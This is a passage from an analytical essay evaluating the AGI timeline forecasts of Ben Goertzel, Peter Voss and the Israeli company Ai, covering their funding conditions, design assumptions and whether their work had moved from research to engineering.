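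- Early 2007: he suggested 2020 for powerful AGI, if there was a concerted effort to fund the field. His own project could get there in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He said that the 2020 date was "not quite out of a hat".
- About 2008: in an online discussion he called it "reasonably likely" that OpenCogPrime could produce human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years with adequate funding. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design worked, and that $1.5 million a year might be enough for amazing results within three.
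- October 2010: Goertzel (2010), a blog post, bet on an "AGI toddler" after five years and $25 million. He allowed that it might take three years, or seven to eight.
- About 2013: the OpenCog team was seeking $80 million for 80 people over eight years. It promised a machine with the general intelligence of a child of three to five within the first five years.
- July 2020: according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), he expected human-level AGI in 5 to 20 years. He thought his own company could "fairly likely" build it in 5 to 7 with reasonable funding.
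- March 2024: Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* gives his range for human-level AGI as three to eight years, with 2029 or 2030 the likeliest. He said that he could be wrong, and he attached no funding condition. The three to five years he gave TechRadar came later that year.
- January 2026: Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, put his best guess at 2027–28. He called a breakthrough in 2026 possible but not probable, again with no funding condition.

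These dates do not form a single series, because a positive Singularity would require far more than a toddler-level AGI. Some also fit together poorly. Goertzel still lacked the money when he published his budget in October 2010. If it had arrived at once, he would have had his toddler-level AGI in late 2015, leaving about a year to reach a Singularity by 2016. He did think the later stages might not take much longer than that.

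The condition also greatly affects how likely AGI is. Suppose a founder thinks a funded team has a 60% chance of succeeding within five years, but that the chance of getting the money soon is only 5%. If the team cannot succeed without the money, the chance of AGI by this route is 3%. A reader who hears only "five years" and "likely" will assume a much higher probability. Goertzel stated his conditions but rarely said how likely he thought anyone was to meet them.

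Goertzel's forecasts since 2024 differ from his earlier ones because they concern what people in general will build, so anyone can check them without asking whether his project was funded. In a 2024 talk, he supported his date by citing Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations of computing power, the rapid improvement of large language models, and his own work on Hyperon. He does not think language models alone will become AGI, though they could be one component.

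Goertzel's dates still vary. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview recorded no earlier than autumn 2025, lists Goertzel's timeline as 2029. Goertzel says there that he agreed with Kurzweil's date of 2029 when Kurzweil published it in 2005. His own talks of 2006 and 2007 gave much earlier dates, but they assumed an effort that nobody was then making. He may have expected AGI in 2029 as things stood, and in 2016 or 2020 if people took his advice. If so, the earlier dates were partly an argument for funding him.

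### The price of a toddler

In his forecast of October 2010, Goertzel showed how he arrived at the cost. He had just finished the last chapter of a 900-page book on the design and believed he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine". He wanted about ten excellent AI programmers, five programmers to make OpenCog run well across many computers, five people for robotics and five for the virtual world. With support staff, a business manager, Pennachin and himself, the team came to 33 people.

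They would cost an average of $130,000 each, including overheads, or about $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office brought the annual total to $5 million, or $25 million over five years. He thought that moving the project to Brazil or China could halve the cost, and that relying more on local staff could reduce it to $10 million.

Goertzel estimated the cost of a year of work carefully, but he assumed the number of years, writing "Let's assume the project runs for 5 years". His own range of three to eight years gives a total of $15 million to $40 million at the same rate, so the uncertainty about the research is much larger than anything he could save by choosing a cheaper city. He had not worked out the timetable in detail, though the detailed staffing plan might lead a potential backer to think he had.

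He defended the design more fully, arguing that if all the parts worked "vaguely as expected", the whole system should lead to human-level AGI. Judging by current computer science, he thought each part was very likely to work. He said he had spent many years on the problem and had checked himself for wishful thinking. He conceded that estimating time is hard for any software project and that several research problems remained, each about the size of a doctoral thesis.

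The predicted date depends on three premises: the design is sufficient for general intelligence, the builders know what work remains, and the stated money will pay for that work. If all three are true, the toddler-level system should arrive roughly on time, but any one of them could be false on its own.

### Whether the design was enough

Goertzel's confidence in the parts does not carry over easily to the whole. Suppose a design has 20 essential parts, each with a 95% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the chance that all 20 will work is only 36%. The odds improve if the builders can replace parts that fail, as Webmind's team did more than once, but the forecast has to include the time each replacement takes. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that parts that work separately will fail when combined, which lowers the odds.

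Readers of the draft book had raised versions of this worry by 2004. Some told Goertzel that the design had too many parts to coordinate. Others thought that BOA and probabilistic logic were not enough without some more fundamental learning method. He agreed that the design was complicated, but said that every simpler one he had found looked unworkable. He also pointed out that critics could never say what the missing method was. That lack of a better proposal may be a good reason to try his, but the critics could still be right that something was missing.

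Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made the best-known criticism in August 2008. He and Goertzel already knew each other from the Extropians list, where both belonged to a minority who thought machines could become vastly more intelligent than people. Goertzel told Shapira that Yudkowsky had once visited Webmind to give a talk on why the company should stop. Goertzel says Yudkowsky believed at the time that he alone knew how to build a safe superintelligence.

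In *Dreams of AI Design*, which does not mention Goertzel or Novamente, Yudkowsky argues that people who want to program AGI tend to think they understand minds because they have one. His example is Aristotle, who thought that the brain cools the blood and that this makes humans more contemplative. A designer could draw an arrow from a box labelled "cold blood" to a box labelled "contemplativeness", but this would not explain how to build anything contemplative. The designer predicts what such a mind would do by imagining being in that state, so the prediction comes from the designer's own brain, whose workings the diagram was supposed to explain. Changing the first label to "lots of neurons" and the arrow to "emergence" does not fix this.

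Yudkowsky contrasted this with discoveries that replaced a word for something mental with a procedure. Bayes's theorem, for example, replaced talk of evidence as whatever justifies a belief with a way to calculate how far an observation should change that belief. Similarly, a programmer may want a computer to make good chess moves but have no idea how to do this before learning about minimax search, in which the program looks ahead through the possible moves and assumes that the opponent will make the best reply. Yudkowsky advised readers never to give venture capital to people who say that their AI will do something "just like humans". He thought they should have to explain what the AI does, and why they expect it to work, without pointing to humans.

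Goertzel agreed with much of this. In Nason's interview *Ben Goertzel*, he calls everyday notions of free will, consciousness and self damaging to an AGI designer unless somebody refines them first. He had learned something similar as a teenager, when he tried to program AI on an Atari with 16K of memory and found that ideas that seemed certain to work did not work at all. Novamente also contained the kind of thing Yudkowsky was asking for. Probabilistic logic is a way to calculate with evidence, and BOA is a definite procedure that programmers can run and measure.

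The criticism is stronger when applied to the claim that these procedures would produce a mind. At the 2009 conference Goertzel explained that different kinds of memory would share one knowledge base and support one another, which he called "cognitive synergy". He had no theory to predict how much intelligence a given amount of synergy would produce. Three of his four answers to critics in 2004 had also appealed to the brain, which is complicated too, has a lot built in, and comes with particular learning mechanisms already wired. These comparisons answer the charge that a mind could not possibly look like Novamente, but they are not evidence that Novamente would be a mind.

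Readers brought up Goertzel in the discussion under the essay, and he replied there. He said that he had no mathematical proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind his estimate of 3 to 10 years. He said the estimate could be a mistake, but "not a naive or stupid mistake", since he had discussed the issues with many knowledgeable people. He thought the way to find out was to fund the project. His reply was a reasonable answer to the suggestion that he had not thought about the problem, but an investor still had no explanation of why these particular parts would add up to a general intelligence, which was Yudkowsky's main question.

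In a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Dreams of AI Design*, one reader thought that investors would do better to ask for specific claims, for example that a chat program would pass for human about as often as the average person does. The same reader doubted the value of machines that learn like infants, partly because it is hard to check whether they are working as intended. The same is true of the AGI toddler, because a program that plays fetch badly might be an infant mind at an early stage or only a poor fetch-playing program, and the builder and the investor can easily disagree about which.

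Some critics were more afraid that Goertzel would succeed than that he would fail. An anonymous reader of his 2010 post was glad that he lacked funding, because nobody had yet worked out how to make a self-improving AI friendly to people. Goertzel replied that theorising without building systems had produced no progress on that problem. Both assumed that the money mattered, so their dispute did not address whether his forecast was right.

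### Whether the builders knew what work remained

Goertzel's estimates of how much he had finished give reason for doubt. In March 2001 his estimate was 85–90%. Three months later, he reported that three people had spent two months on the rewrite in C and that it was about a third done. At that pace, they would have finished in the autumn. In early 2007 he described Novamente as "maybe 40 percent complete", and in October 2010, after OpenCog had joined the effort, he again put the figure at maybe 40%.

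The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2001 rewrite may have covered a smaller design and, as Goertzel noted in 2010, the percentage depended on how one measured it. He also explained that progress had been uneven because, apart from the basic infrastructure, his team had mostly built what its customers needed. Still, a percentage is useful for planning only if the total stays fairly fixed. Here the total probably grew as the team learned more, as is normal in research, so in 2010 nobody could say how long the remaining 60% would take.

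Even a complete list of missing components would not have shown what work remained. Goertzel trusted his experience to tell a tractable thesis-sized problem from an "intractable conundrum". Experienced researchers can do this to some extent, but they learn it from problems that somebody eventually solved, and no one had solved these. A doctoral student can also change topic when a problem proves too hard. If the design needs every part, Goertzel's team could not drop a problem without changing the design.

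In 2007 Goertzel warned his audience that it is easier to predict what will happen than when, and pointed out that Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take. Goertzel had less to go on, since Microsoft could learn from earlier versions of Windows. He then gave dates anyway, because his listeners wanted them and probably because a funder would too.

### What the money could buy

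Money would have helped. A team working full time on one design can get more done than a few people fitting it around contracts, and Novamente's engineers would no longer have had to build whatever the customer wanted. The 2010 budget was also realistic about salaries and hiring. Goertzel thought that at least half the staff should already have worked on Novamente or OpenCog, because otherwise the team would spend too long getting up to speed. In a team of 33 that is about 17 people, and he said he could draw on former colleagues who would gladly return.

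A salary pays for a year of someone's attempts, but those attempts produce a result only when the person knows how to get one, and nobody knew how to solve the research problems in the plan. Goertzel made much the same point about his competitors in 2020, when he said that OpenAI and DeepMind, which had far more money than he did, were spending it on "intellectual dead ends". He evidently believed that money is useless without a sound design, so the budget could be no more reliable than his belief in CogPrime.

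His view of the hardware also seems to have changed. In 2010 he thought he could build a human-level machine with the computers then available. By 2020, according to Mind Matters, he saw the poor fit between existing computing infrastructure and AGI as a major problem. This suggests that a team with $25 million might have met at least one expensive obstacle it had not budgeted for, though it does not show that an artificial toddler was impossible on the machines of 2010.

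Even granting the premises, the five years in the 2007 talk were a best case, since they applied only if "everything went right". Research projects usually lose time somewhere, and Webmind had lost it repeatedly. An investor would want to know how long the work was likely to take with some setbacks, and Goertzel's only estimate of that was the seven or eight years at the top of his 2010 range.

### What would count against the forecast

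Goertzel's defence is that, as far as he could recall, he had always made his forecasts conditional on adequate funding. Webmind had such funding for a short time, while Novamente and OpenCog never did. His defence is accurate for the forecasts he made between 2006 and 2010, and critics usually gave it less weight than it deserves. Anyone who counts "five years" from 2007 as a failed prediction of AGI in 2012 has left out the funding condition. By 2010 OpenCog could expect, at most, enough money to pay a handful of people for two years, some help from students at Xiamen University in China, and a little money from Novamente's contracts.

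A forecast conditional on funding doesn't become more credible because the funding never came. Several people with enough money had told Goertzel they were interested, and he thought they would pay if they were confident of success. He needed a striking demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik", to give them that confidence, but he couldn't build one without their money. He had described nearly the same plan in 2004. The project therefore lacked funding partly because it had little to show, though investors also had little reason to spend their own money on so distant a goal.

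Webmind's funded years are the closest thing to a test of these forecasts. Its $21 million was not much less than the $25 million Goertzel asked for in 2010, and its AI team of about 45 was larger than the one he wanted then. His plan called for 165 person-years of work. Webmind's team could have supplied at most 135 in three years, and probably supplied far fewer because it grew gradually and also worked on products. Goertzel ended up with a prototype, from which he learned a good deal about what not to do.

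The test is imperfect because computers were slower, the design was less mature, and five years is longer than three. But Goertzel says that CogPrime is the same design he had been refining since about 1996, so he cannot treat Webmind as an unrelated project. The team had also twice believed that it was close to a thinking machine while investors were still paying its salaries. Those expectations failed even though the team had funding, so they are better evidence of how well he judged the remaining work than anything that happened at Novamente.

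The later projects are harder to use as tests, because Goertzel's estimate of the funding he needed kept changing. About 2008 he thought that $1.5 million a year might be enough to move at full speed. In 2010 his figure was $2 million to $5 million a year, depending on the country, and by about 2013 it was $10 million a year for the full plan. In 2020 he was still waiting for "reasonable funding". In 2024 SingularityNET was offering other developers more than $1 million in grants for work on beneficial AGI, which would have paid for about eight months of OpenCogPrime at his lowest earlier estimate. But he could always say that there had been too little money, or that it had come too late or gone to the wrong things.

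Goertzel could have prevented this by naming the sum, the team that would receive it and the results expected each year. The 2004 appeal came close, since it gave a sum of $80,000, a deadline and a description of what the program would do. About a year after that deadline, the simulated world existed but the language was mostly missing. If the appeal raised the full amount, Goertzel's team missed a small conditional forecast. If it did not, donors could still have learned something from how far the team got with what it had.

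A funder could also have checked whether the estimated time remaining shrank. In 2007 Goertzel estimated that he needed five years of proper funding. In 2010 he estimated five years to reach the level of a toddler, and in 2020 he estimated five to seven to reach human-level AGI. He wrote in 2010 that his answer had hardly changed in five years and probably would not change much in the next five. But people had been working on the design throughout, though slowly. If they were completing a known list of tasks, a funded team should have had less left to do each time. The nearly constant estimate suggests that they were discovering new tasks about as fast as they finished old ones, or that Goertzel was not basing his estimate on a count of tasks.

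In his reply under Yudkowsky's essay, Goertzel wrote that he would consider the work about equally worthwhile if his estimate were wrong by a factor of five, but that a factor of ten would make him think seriously about a different design, or about brain scanning or quantum hardware instead. His estimate was 3 to 10 years from the arrival of adequate funding, so an error of five times would make it 15 to 50 years, and an error of ten times 30 to 100. A researcher who loves the problem can reasonably work on those terms, but few of the investors he was approaching could have waited that long.

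## Adaptive AI and the claim that only engineering remains

Goertzel admitted that his design still contained unsolved research problems, but Peter Voss has twice announced that his own project was past the research stage. In April 2005, his company, Adaptive AI, posted a notice titled *Job* on the SL4 mailing list, reporting that it had "recently made the transition from research and prototyping to full-scale development" and was looking for a chief technical officer. Some twenty years later, with a team of twelve, Voss again wrote that the research stage was over.

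A project moves from research to engineering once somebody knows an approach that works and people only have to carry it out. Engineers can still finish late, but they can list the remaining tasks and compare each one with something they have built before. Researchers often can't, because the next experiment may change what they need to do. If Voss was right that only engineering remained, he had good grounds for giving a date and for expecting more staff to bring it closer.

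Voss had already succeeded at engineering. In Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, an interview from about spring 2026, he recalls starting out in electronics and then building a company that sold accounting and management software to smaller businesses. The company went from a garage to a stock-market listing in seven years. But its software could only show an error message or crash when it met a situation that a programmer had not anticipated. After leaving the company, he spent five years studying philosophy, psychology and earlier work in AI to find out what such software lacked.

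### A few functions and a great deal of learning

*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) sets out the resulting theory and outlines a design, but leaves out some of the algorithms because they are company property. Voss defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. A general learner has to learn without a programmer's help, choose what to learn according to its goals, and fit new knowledge into what it already has. He accepts that this generality can weaken performance at a particular task. He writes that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM's engineers had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases.

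As a first approximation, Voss thinks general intelligence requires five abilities:

- remembering and recognising patterns in the world
- relating patterns by similarity, difference and association
- learning and carrying out actions
- using feedback about goals
- adjusting its own settings, such as how much it explores

The abilities have to work together, in real time and on many kinds of data. The system acquires its knowledge and skills by using these abilities, so programmers do not have to load a database of facts or write a program for each job. Voss thought this would save the most work, because programmers would solve the problem of learning once instead of solving a new problem for every use. The design, like Webmind's, was for a seed AI.

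He also wanted to build animal abilities before adult human ones. He thought the hard part was the flexible learning of a higher primate or a young child, and that working on robotics, language or formal logic at this stage was "a costly sideshow". The system would not need sharp senses or skilful hands, since Helen Keller was intelligent despite being deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking was intelligent despite being almost completely paralysed.

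Voss did not want to copy the brain. He argued that engineers had found it much easier to build planes than to reverse-engineer birds. He also rejected breeding programs until one became intelligent, partly because no known function measures general intelligence on a single scale, so the process would have nothing to optimise. His own engineers faced a milder form of this problem. They could use judgement instead of a numerical score, but they still had to tell whether each version was more generally intelligent than the last. Voss conceded that no agreed tests existed for the low-level intelligence he was trying to build, and he expected to develop better tests as the project went on.

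### One network in a two-dimensional world

The prototype kept everything it learned in a single network of nodes and links. It represented a thing as a pattern of numbers, one for each feature its senses could detect. Suppose it had stored a ball as size 4, redness 8 and speed 0. A new object of size 4.1 and redness 7.9 might fall within the tolerance for that pattern. The system would then adjust the stored numbers slightly, which Voss calls "nudging", instead of adding a new pattern. An object that differed more would get its own pattern, and the system would later delete patterns that proved unimportant.

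Some links recorded that one pattern tended to follow another or appear near it. When the system recognised something, activation spread along the links and made related patterns easier to recognise. This activation also served as short-term memory. Other links tied patterns to actions, and feedback strengthened or weakened those links.

The network perceived and acted on its environment through "probes", which were interchangeable virtual senses and limbs. The system could direct its senses to part of a scene and choose how much detail to take in, since even a fairly simple environment contains more information than a program can process. A special probe let it monitor and change its internal settings. The team worked in a simulated two-dimensional world because Voss thought working with robots would take time and money but add little to their understanding of intelligence.

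All this ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. Voss reports that the system could process several complex patterns a second against a store of well over a million features, even before it was tuned for speed. This gave him an advantage over Webmind, whose version 0.5 was too slow for anyone to teach. The project was also very small. In *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, a message from that December, Voss (2002) advertised for one or two people to design and run training tasks, offering mostly "equity and satisfaction" and a little cash.

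He had proposed three such tasks in his paper:

- **Security monitor:** The system watches a detailed scene, such as a factory, and learns what normal looks like simply by being exposed to it. A trainer shows it examples of minor disturbances. It then has to signal green for normal, yellow for a minor disturbance and red for anything else, and learn to look more closely before it chooses between yellow and red.
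- **Sight assistant:** The system moves a simulated eye around several rooms on spoken commands. It names at least a hundred objects, and a trainer can teach it new ones at any time.
- **Maze explorer:** The system steers a creature among moving obstacles, finds out which objects help or harm it, and learns to reach hidden rewards. A trainer can also teach the creature tricks, as one would a dog.

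Voss wrote that other programs had done such tasks "many times before" and that they were no breakthrough in themselves. He thought the achievement would be one engine doing all of them "without any task-specific programming or parameterization".

That would have been worth achieving, but designers can't easily establish it with tasks they have chosen themselves. A designer who knows that the engine must tell yellow from red can build in adjustable resolution from the start, and then nobody needs to write code for the security task. The engine also accepted actions that a programmer had set up in a configuration script, so knowledge of a task could enter there too. A stricter test would freeze the program and let an outsider choose a fourth task. The paper does not report such a test, or any scores on the original three.

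### Four premises for a short path

Voss wrote that building AGI would be hard, but "not nearly as difficult as most experts think". His case depends on four premises: that general intelligence needs only a few functions, that higher thought is an elaboration of those functions, that existing technology can implement them, and that hardly anyone had tried this approach.

Voss's best support for the first premise is that people can handle problems far outside the environment in which they evolved. Many researchers who built robots at the time believed that intelligence is always specific to a niche. In a section written with Shane Legg, Voss replied that humans are an obvious counterexample. This is a good reply to the view that general intelligence is impossible, but it does not show how many mechanisms produce it. A list of functions can be short because each item is broad. Relating patterns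 by similarity includes noticing that two dogs look alike and that two court cases depend on the same principle, and a programmer may need quite different methods for each. Voss also thought that intelligence emerges when the components are integrated, but like Goertzel, he had no theory of how much intelligence would emerge.

Voss called his second premise controversial. He supported it with the small genetic differences between humans and higher animals, the short time in which evolution produced them, and findings from developmental and cognitive psychology. But this evidence concerns the difference between apes and humans, so it would help only a builder who already had a system equal to an ape, and nobody had one. Even a small design change can take a long time to find. Voss lists deduction, abstract concepts, language and logic among the abilities still to come and says they all derive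 from lower-level ones, but he does not show how.

Voss has since put more weight on what animals lack. He told Boom Room that human intelligence is special because people learn interactively, build abstractions on other abstractions, and think about their own thinking. In his view, animals cannot build such layers of abstraction and can hardly think about their own thinking. This is compatible with his earlier theory, since an elaboration can have large effects, but it means that a program with the mind of a dog would leave the most important part of the theory untested.

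The third premise comes closest to the claim that only engineering remains. Voss described the design's key innovation as its selection and integration of established technologies, and he believed the hardware and software of 2002 were adequate for the right design. But near the end of the same paper he called several crucial areas "sadly under-researched". They included learning in real time without a teacher, handling patterns that unfold over time, networks that reorganise themselves, and systems that tune their own settings. These were central parts of his design. He also described "an engineering approach" as a willingness to experiment with poorly understood algorithms. A team that has to experiment to find out which algorithm works is still doing research, even though engineers sometimes work this way.

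Voss promised to settle the principles of human-level AI at small scale, so that only expansion would remain. He presented the prototype only as a proof of concept and expected to need "very substantial resources" to scale up the system's storage and processing. Critics who accuse him of promising human-level AI on a 2002 desktop computer are therefore wrong.

Voss's evidence for the fourth premise was his guess at how few AI researchers shared his aims and outlook, which he admitted was a caricature. He concluded that researchers had abandoned AGI more than they had failed at it. His survey of other projects is less encouraging. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had built a virtual learner close to his design on a Connection Machine, the supercomputer that Goertzel had found awkward to program. They later abandoned the work, and Voss thought the hardware was probably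 part of the reason. He also mentioned researchers who doubted that AGI was possible because they had tried and failed when young. A neglected approach might produce AGI quickly, but its neglect isn't evidence that it would, and at least some people had tried this one and given up.

Voss expected the solution to look "rather obvious in retrospect". Many solutions do, but that is weak evidence of how long they take to find.

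### Three to six years

The 2002 paper promised practical results only "in the foreseeable future". Voss gave a more specific timeline in *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (Voss 2006). He recalled that AI researchers fifty years earlier had thought they could solve the problem in five or ten years, then gave a similar estimate himself. He said that "No fundamental technology still needs to be invented", though he admitted that this was a strong statement. He was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six. He expected AGI to go far beyond human ability within months of arriving.

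The text comes from a lecture Voss gave on 10 December 2005, so the company's projection ran from the end of 2008 to the end of 2011. Unlike Goertzel in the same period, Voss did not make these dates conditional on funding. Nobody had built AGI by the end of 2011, or by the end of 2015, when his outer limit of ten years ended.

According to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Adaptive AI completed its "first generation AGI engine" in 2008. Voss now calls this technology a kind of "proto-AGI", which could think, reason and learn like a human "to some limited extent". He went on trying to build AGI, so the engine did not fulfil the forecast early, despite its name.

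### Call centres and restarts

In 2008 Voss launched Smart Action, a company that used the engine to answer telephone calls for businesses. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, he said that people hate reaching a computer when they call a company, and that his product would "have you hate it less". The business survived, but Voss told Futurism that customers' particular needs had come to take up all of the company's attention and that "our AGI research was essentially halted."

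Voss told Emerj that putting human knowledge into a system by hand is always the quicker and cheaper way to get good results, so a company that sells AI comes under great pressure to make it narrow. This is a believable account of the economics, but it also suggests that the engine fell short. In 2002 Voss had argued that a general learner would sharply reduce the cost of programming, because users could teach it new jobs. Call centre work should suit such a learner, since it is repetitive and there are manuals to learn from. If it was cheaper to write the rules by hand, the engine could not yet learn the job well enough to deliver the saving that was supposed to set it apart. That does not refute the theory, because an immature learner may lose to handwritten rules and later overtake them.

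Voss told Boom Room that his investors did not share his ambition to reach human-level AI. According to a biographical note from the futurist Lifeboat Foundation, he ran Smart Action until 2013. Futurism dates his next company, AGI Innovations, to early 2014. It had $4 million and a 30-month project to combine and extend the earlier research in "a next-generation AGI engine prototype". Nine years earlier, Adaptive AI had announced that it had moved from prototyping to full-scale development. In his interview with Emerj, from the AGI Innovations period, Voss mentioned 18 months and three years as possible waits for near-human AI, though the interviewer heard nothing conclusive.

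The new work led to a personal assistant called Aigo and, in 2017, to a company of that name. The pattern then repeated. In *The Secret is Out*, a recent post about his plans, Voss writes that a dedicated AGI prototype gave several impressive demonstrations around 2019, and that the company turned to commercial work shortly afterwards. His team added many handwritten rules for language, logic and business to make the system reliable in call centres. He calls this stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap" "with eyes wide open".

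The resulting product had customers. Voss told Boom Room that the retailer 1-800-Flowers used to hire 3,000 people for two weeks around Valentine's Day, and that his system automated 90% of its support chats. He puts total revenue from the commercial versions at more than $100 million. The automation and revenue figures both come from Voss's company. If accurate, they are evidence that the product was useful, but its handwritten rules make it hard to tell how much of that usefulness came from general learning.

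Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, wrote that progress towards AGI had been "much slower than expected or necessary", and blamed the field's neglect of what human thinking requires. Their own system also needed extensive changes. Its rules had become an obstacle, and its developers would have to replace them and various hard-coded functions with concepts that the system could learn and revise. It also no longer had vision or other senses beyond speech and text. The 2002 plan had been to build perception and animal-level learning first and add language later. Commercial work had reversed that order, so the project had never properly tested whether language develops from the lower abilities.

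### Fifty people and two years

In late 2024 Voss put the commercial business on hold and returned to AGI. In his undated post *The Secret is Out*, he writes that the new project began "just over a year ago", so the post dates from about the turn of 2025–26. A reader's comment links to an image with January 2026 in its URL, which is consistent with that date.

The target is more precise than it was in 2005. Voss wants a program on a single ordinary computer that can learn any cognitive task a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no more time, help or training material than the person would need. His team has removed the handwritten rules from the commercial engine and restored its vision. He calls about half of the team's twelve members "AI psychologists". They write lessons and tests for the system as if it were a growing child. He reports that the system has reached roughly the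 language and reasoning of a three- to four-year-old with less than ten person-years of work, and that the team is halfway to the level of a five-year-old.

Voss has identified tasks for about 50 more people and thinks he could reach the adult level with them within 18 to 24 months. He concedes that "a great number of specific problems" remain but sees no fundamental ones. He writes that the project is "definitely not at a research stage", and he expects that more staff will be enough to solve the remaining problems. If the new staff had started on the day of the post, the work would end between mid-2027 and early 2028. He later told Boom Room that the system could reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months, pending funding, which would mean about autumn 2027. Voss now makes the kind of conditional forecast that Goertzel used.

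The staffing plan implies about 93 to 124 person-years of work. That would be a modest amount of work for AGI, but the timetable leaves little time for training. About four-fifths of the enlarged team would be newcomers, whereas Goertzel had wanted no more than half. Most of Voss's current staff have been on the project for eight years or more, which suggests that the system takes a while to learn.

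Voss also told Boom Room that he believes he could have built AGI twenty years ago with a lot of money and effort. No one can check that claim, but his lists of remaining work give some indication of how much progress the project has made since then.

| Ability | Voss, 2002 | Voss and Jovanović, 2023 | Voss, about the turn of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Form abstract and merged concepts | Add real-time and background concept formation | More abstract comprehension |
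| Language | Acquire structured language | Develop advanced language abilities | Greater language competence |
| Reasoning | Deduction, logic and problem-solving methods | Advanced reasoning and problem solving | Better reasoning and problem solving |
| Self-monitoring | More awareness and control of internal states | Extend metacognition | Better metacognition, including understanding other minds |

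The entries are similar, but that doesn't rule out progress. The later systems held conversations for paying customers, which the 2002 prototype was not meant to do. A heading such as "reasoning" can stay on a list however much the program improves, so a team can't use such a list to estimate the time remaining. A list of engineering tasks would specify what the program has to do before each item counts as finished.

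### How a project could show that it has crossed over

Parts of the Aigo project are clearly engineering. The system has to look things up in its network constantly, so the team built its own fast store. Voss and Jovanović report that it completed a million searches in under half a second, while a commercial graph database took more than twelve minutes. The company ran this comparison itself, but anyone with both programs could repeat it, and everybody agrees on what a faster search is. The speed does not show that the network can form a new concept, since the store could be just as fast even if the theory of how minds work behind the project were wrong.

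To show that only engineering remains, the team would first need a stable set of learning algorithms. If the approach works, new lessons and perhaps more memory should then be enough to take the system from the level of a four-year-old to that of a six-year-old. Voss told Boom Room that his team keeps improving the "fundamental" algorithms and then retrains the system from scratch, which takes at most a couple of hours. Webmind's team would have envied such quick experiments, which are a great advantage. But the repeated changes to the fundamental algorithms suggest that Voss's team is still finding out which ones work.

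The company also needs tests that it did not write. Voss and Jovanović point out that developers may design tests around what their system can do rather than what it should do, and they recommend that an informed outsider develop the benchmarks. The main result in their paper came from a test they wrote themselves. They gave Aigo and two leading chatbots of mid-2023 a list of 419 simple facts, some of which corrected earlier ones, and then asked 737 questions. Aigo answered 89% correctly, Claude 2 answered 35%, and GPT-4 answered less than 1%. They write that GPT-4 was unable to perform the test. This is evidence that Aigo was good at remembering and updating simple statements, which is what its network was built for. It is weak evidence about general intelligence, and the two chatbots are long out of date.

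The age levels raise the same difficulty. A four-year-old can talk about things that no curriculum covers, and a program that passes the tests written for its own lessons may not be able to. Voss says that the team checks each milestone with standard cognitive tests as well as its own, and independent examiners could repeat the standard ones. The system also has to pass more than 20,000 regression tests, which check that a new version responds at least as well as the old one, but they can't show whether it copes with something new.

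Short-term forecasts would also help. Voss could state in advance what the five-year-old level requires and when the system will reach it, then do the same for six and seven. If several of these dates held, readers would have some reason to believe the later ones. But Voss expects the system to do most of its own learning from about the level of an eight- to ten-year-old. Progress would then depend on an ability the system has not yet shown, instead of on his staff's teaching. The years of childhood also do not require equal amounts of programming, so progress from three to five is a weak guide to the effort needed to get from five to adulthood.

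An investor can also test the claim that only manpower is missing by paying for ten of the fifty extra staff first. If the claim is true, work should speed up visibly once those ten know the system. If they mostly discover new problems, the project is still in research.

Voss has suggested a good test of AGI, in which the program learns a new job as easily as a person does. His example is a call centre, where a new employee reads the manuals, listens to some calls and starts work, knowing when to ask a supervisor. His company could try a limited version long before its program has the knowledge of a graduate. An outside firm would pick a simple support job that the developers have not seen and supply only the material it gives to new staff. The developers would add no rules, and the firm would compare the program's calls with those of a human beginner. Call centres used Voss's earlier systems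 only after people had written much of the necessary knowledge into them by hand.

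## Other ventures, and why founders' forecasts run early

Before Voss, an Israeli company called Artificial Intelligence NV, or Ai, had measured its program by the age of a child. In 2001 it announced that the program, Hal, had the language of an 18-month-old and would reach an adult level in about ten years. Two research projects of the same period also named a year, and they and Ai took quite different approaches. Early dates may therefore not have been just a habit of the small circle that Goertzel and Voss belonged to.

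### Three more dated promises

Ai wanted a program that could pass the Turing test. In *Creating AI*, Treister-Goren and Hutchens describe following Alan Turing's suggestion that it might be easier to build a child's mind and educate it than to write an adult's. Their program, Hal, began with the letters of the alphabet and a preference for reward over punishment. One statistical model predicted the next character in a conversation, and another learned which outputs the trainer rewarded. Hal found words by joining characters into chunks, and it learned to generalise by treating pairs of symbols as equivalent. When a reply went wrong, the trainer deleted the bad part, which counted as a punishment, and typed a better ending.

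At the first milestone, a psycholinguist read a transcript and concluded that Hal conversed like a 15-month-old child. Hal used about 10 words and responded sensibly to about 60. Treister-Goren and Hutchens called this passing the Turing test at that age, but they do not mention any real infant for the judge to compare it with. She also knew Hal was a program, yet explained its errors as a child's. When the trainer asked for "book" and Hal answered "block", she said the two words sounded similar, although Hal received only typed characters. The test was easy to pass because the judge was so willing to treat Hal as a child, and because Hal had few chances to go wrong with only about ten words.

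In *Computer babbles like a baby* (Chen, 2001), the company's president, Jack Dunietz, said that by 2010 computers like Hal would talk naturally with people and run switchboards and diaries. *Hal! When will you grow up?* (Goldin, 2001) gave the company's goal as an adult Hal within ten years. The program was then little more than a year old and already talked like an 18-month-old, which put it ahead of a child's pace. Treister-Goren and Hutchens wrote that the project had "complete financial backing" but gave no sum. Hutchens left in 2001. Ai's website later offered a chatbot, but the company had not produced an adult Hal by 2011, the later of the two target dates.

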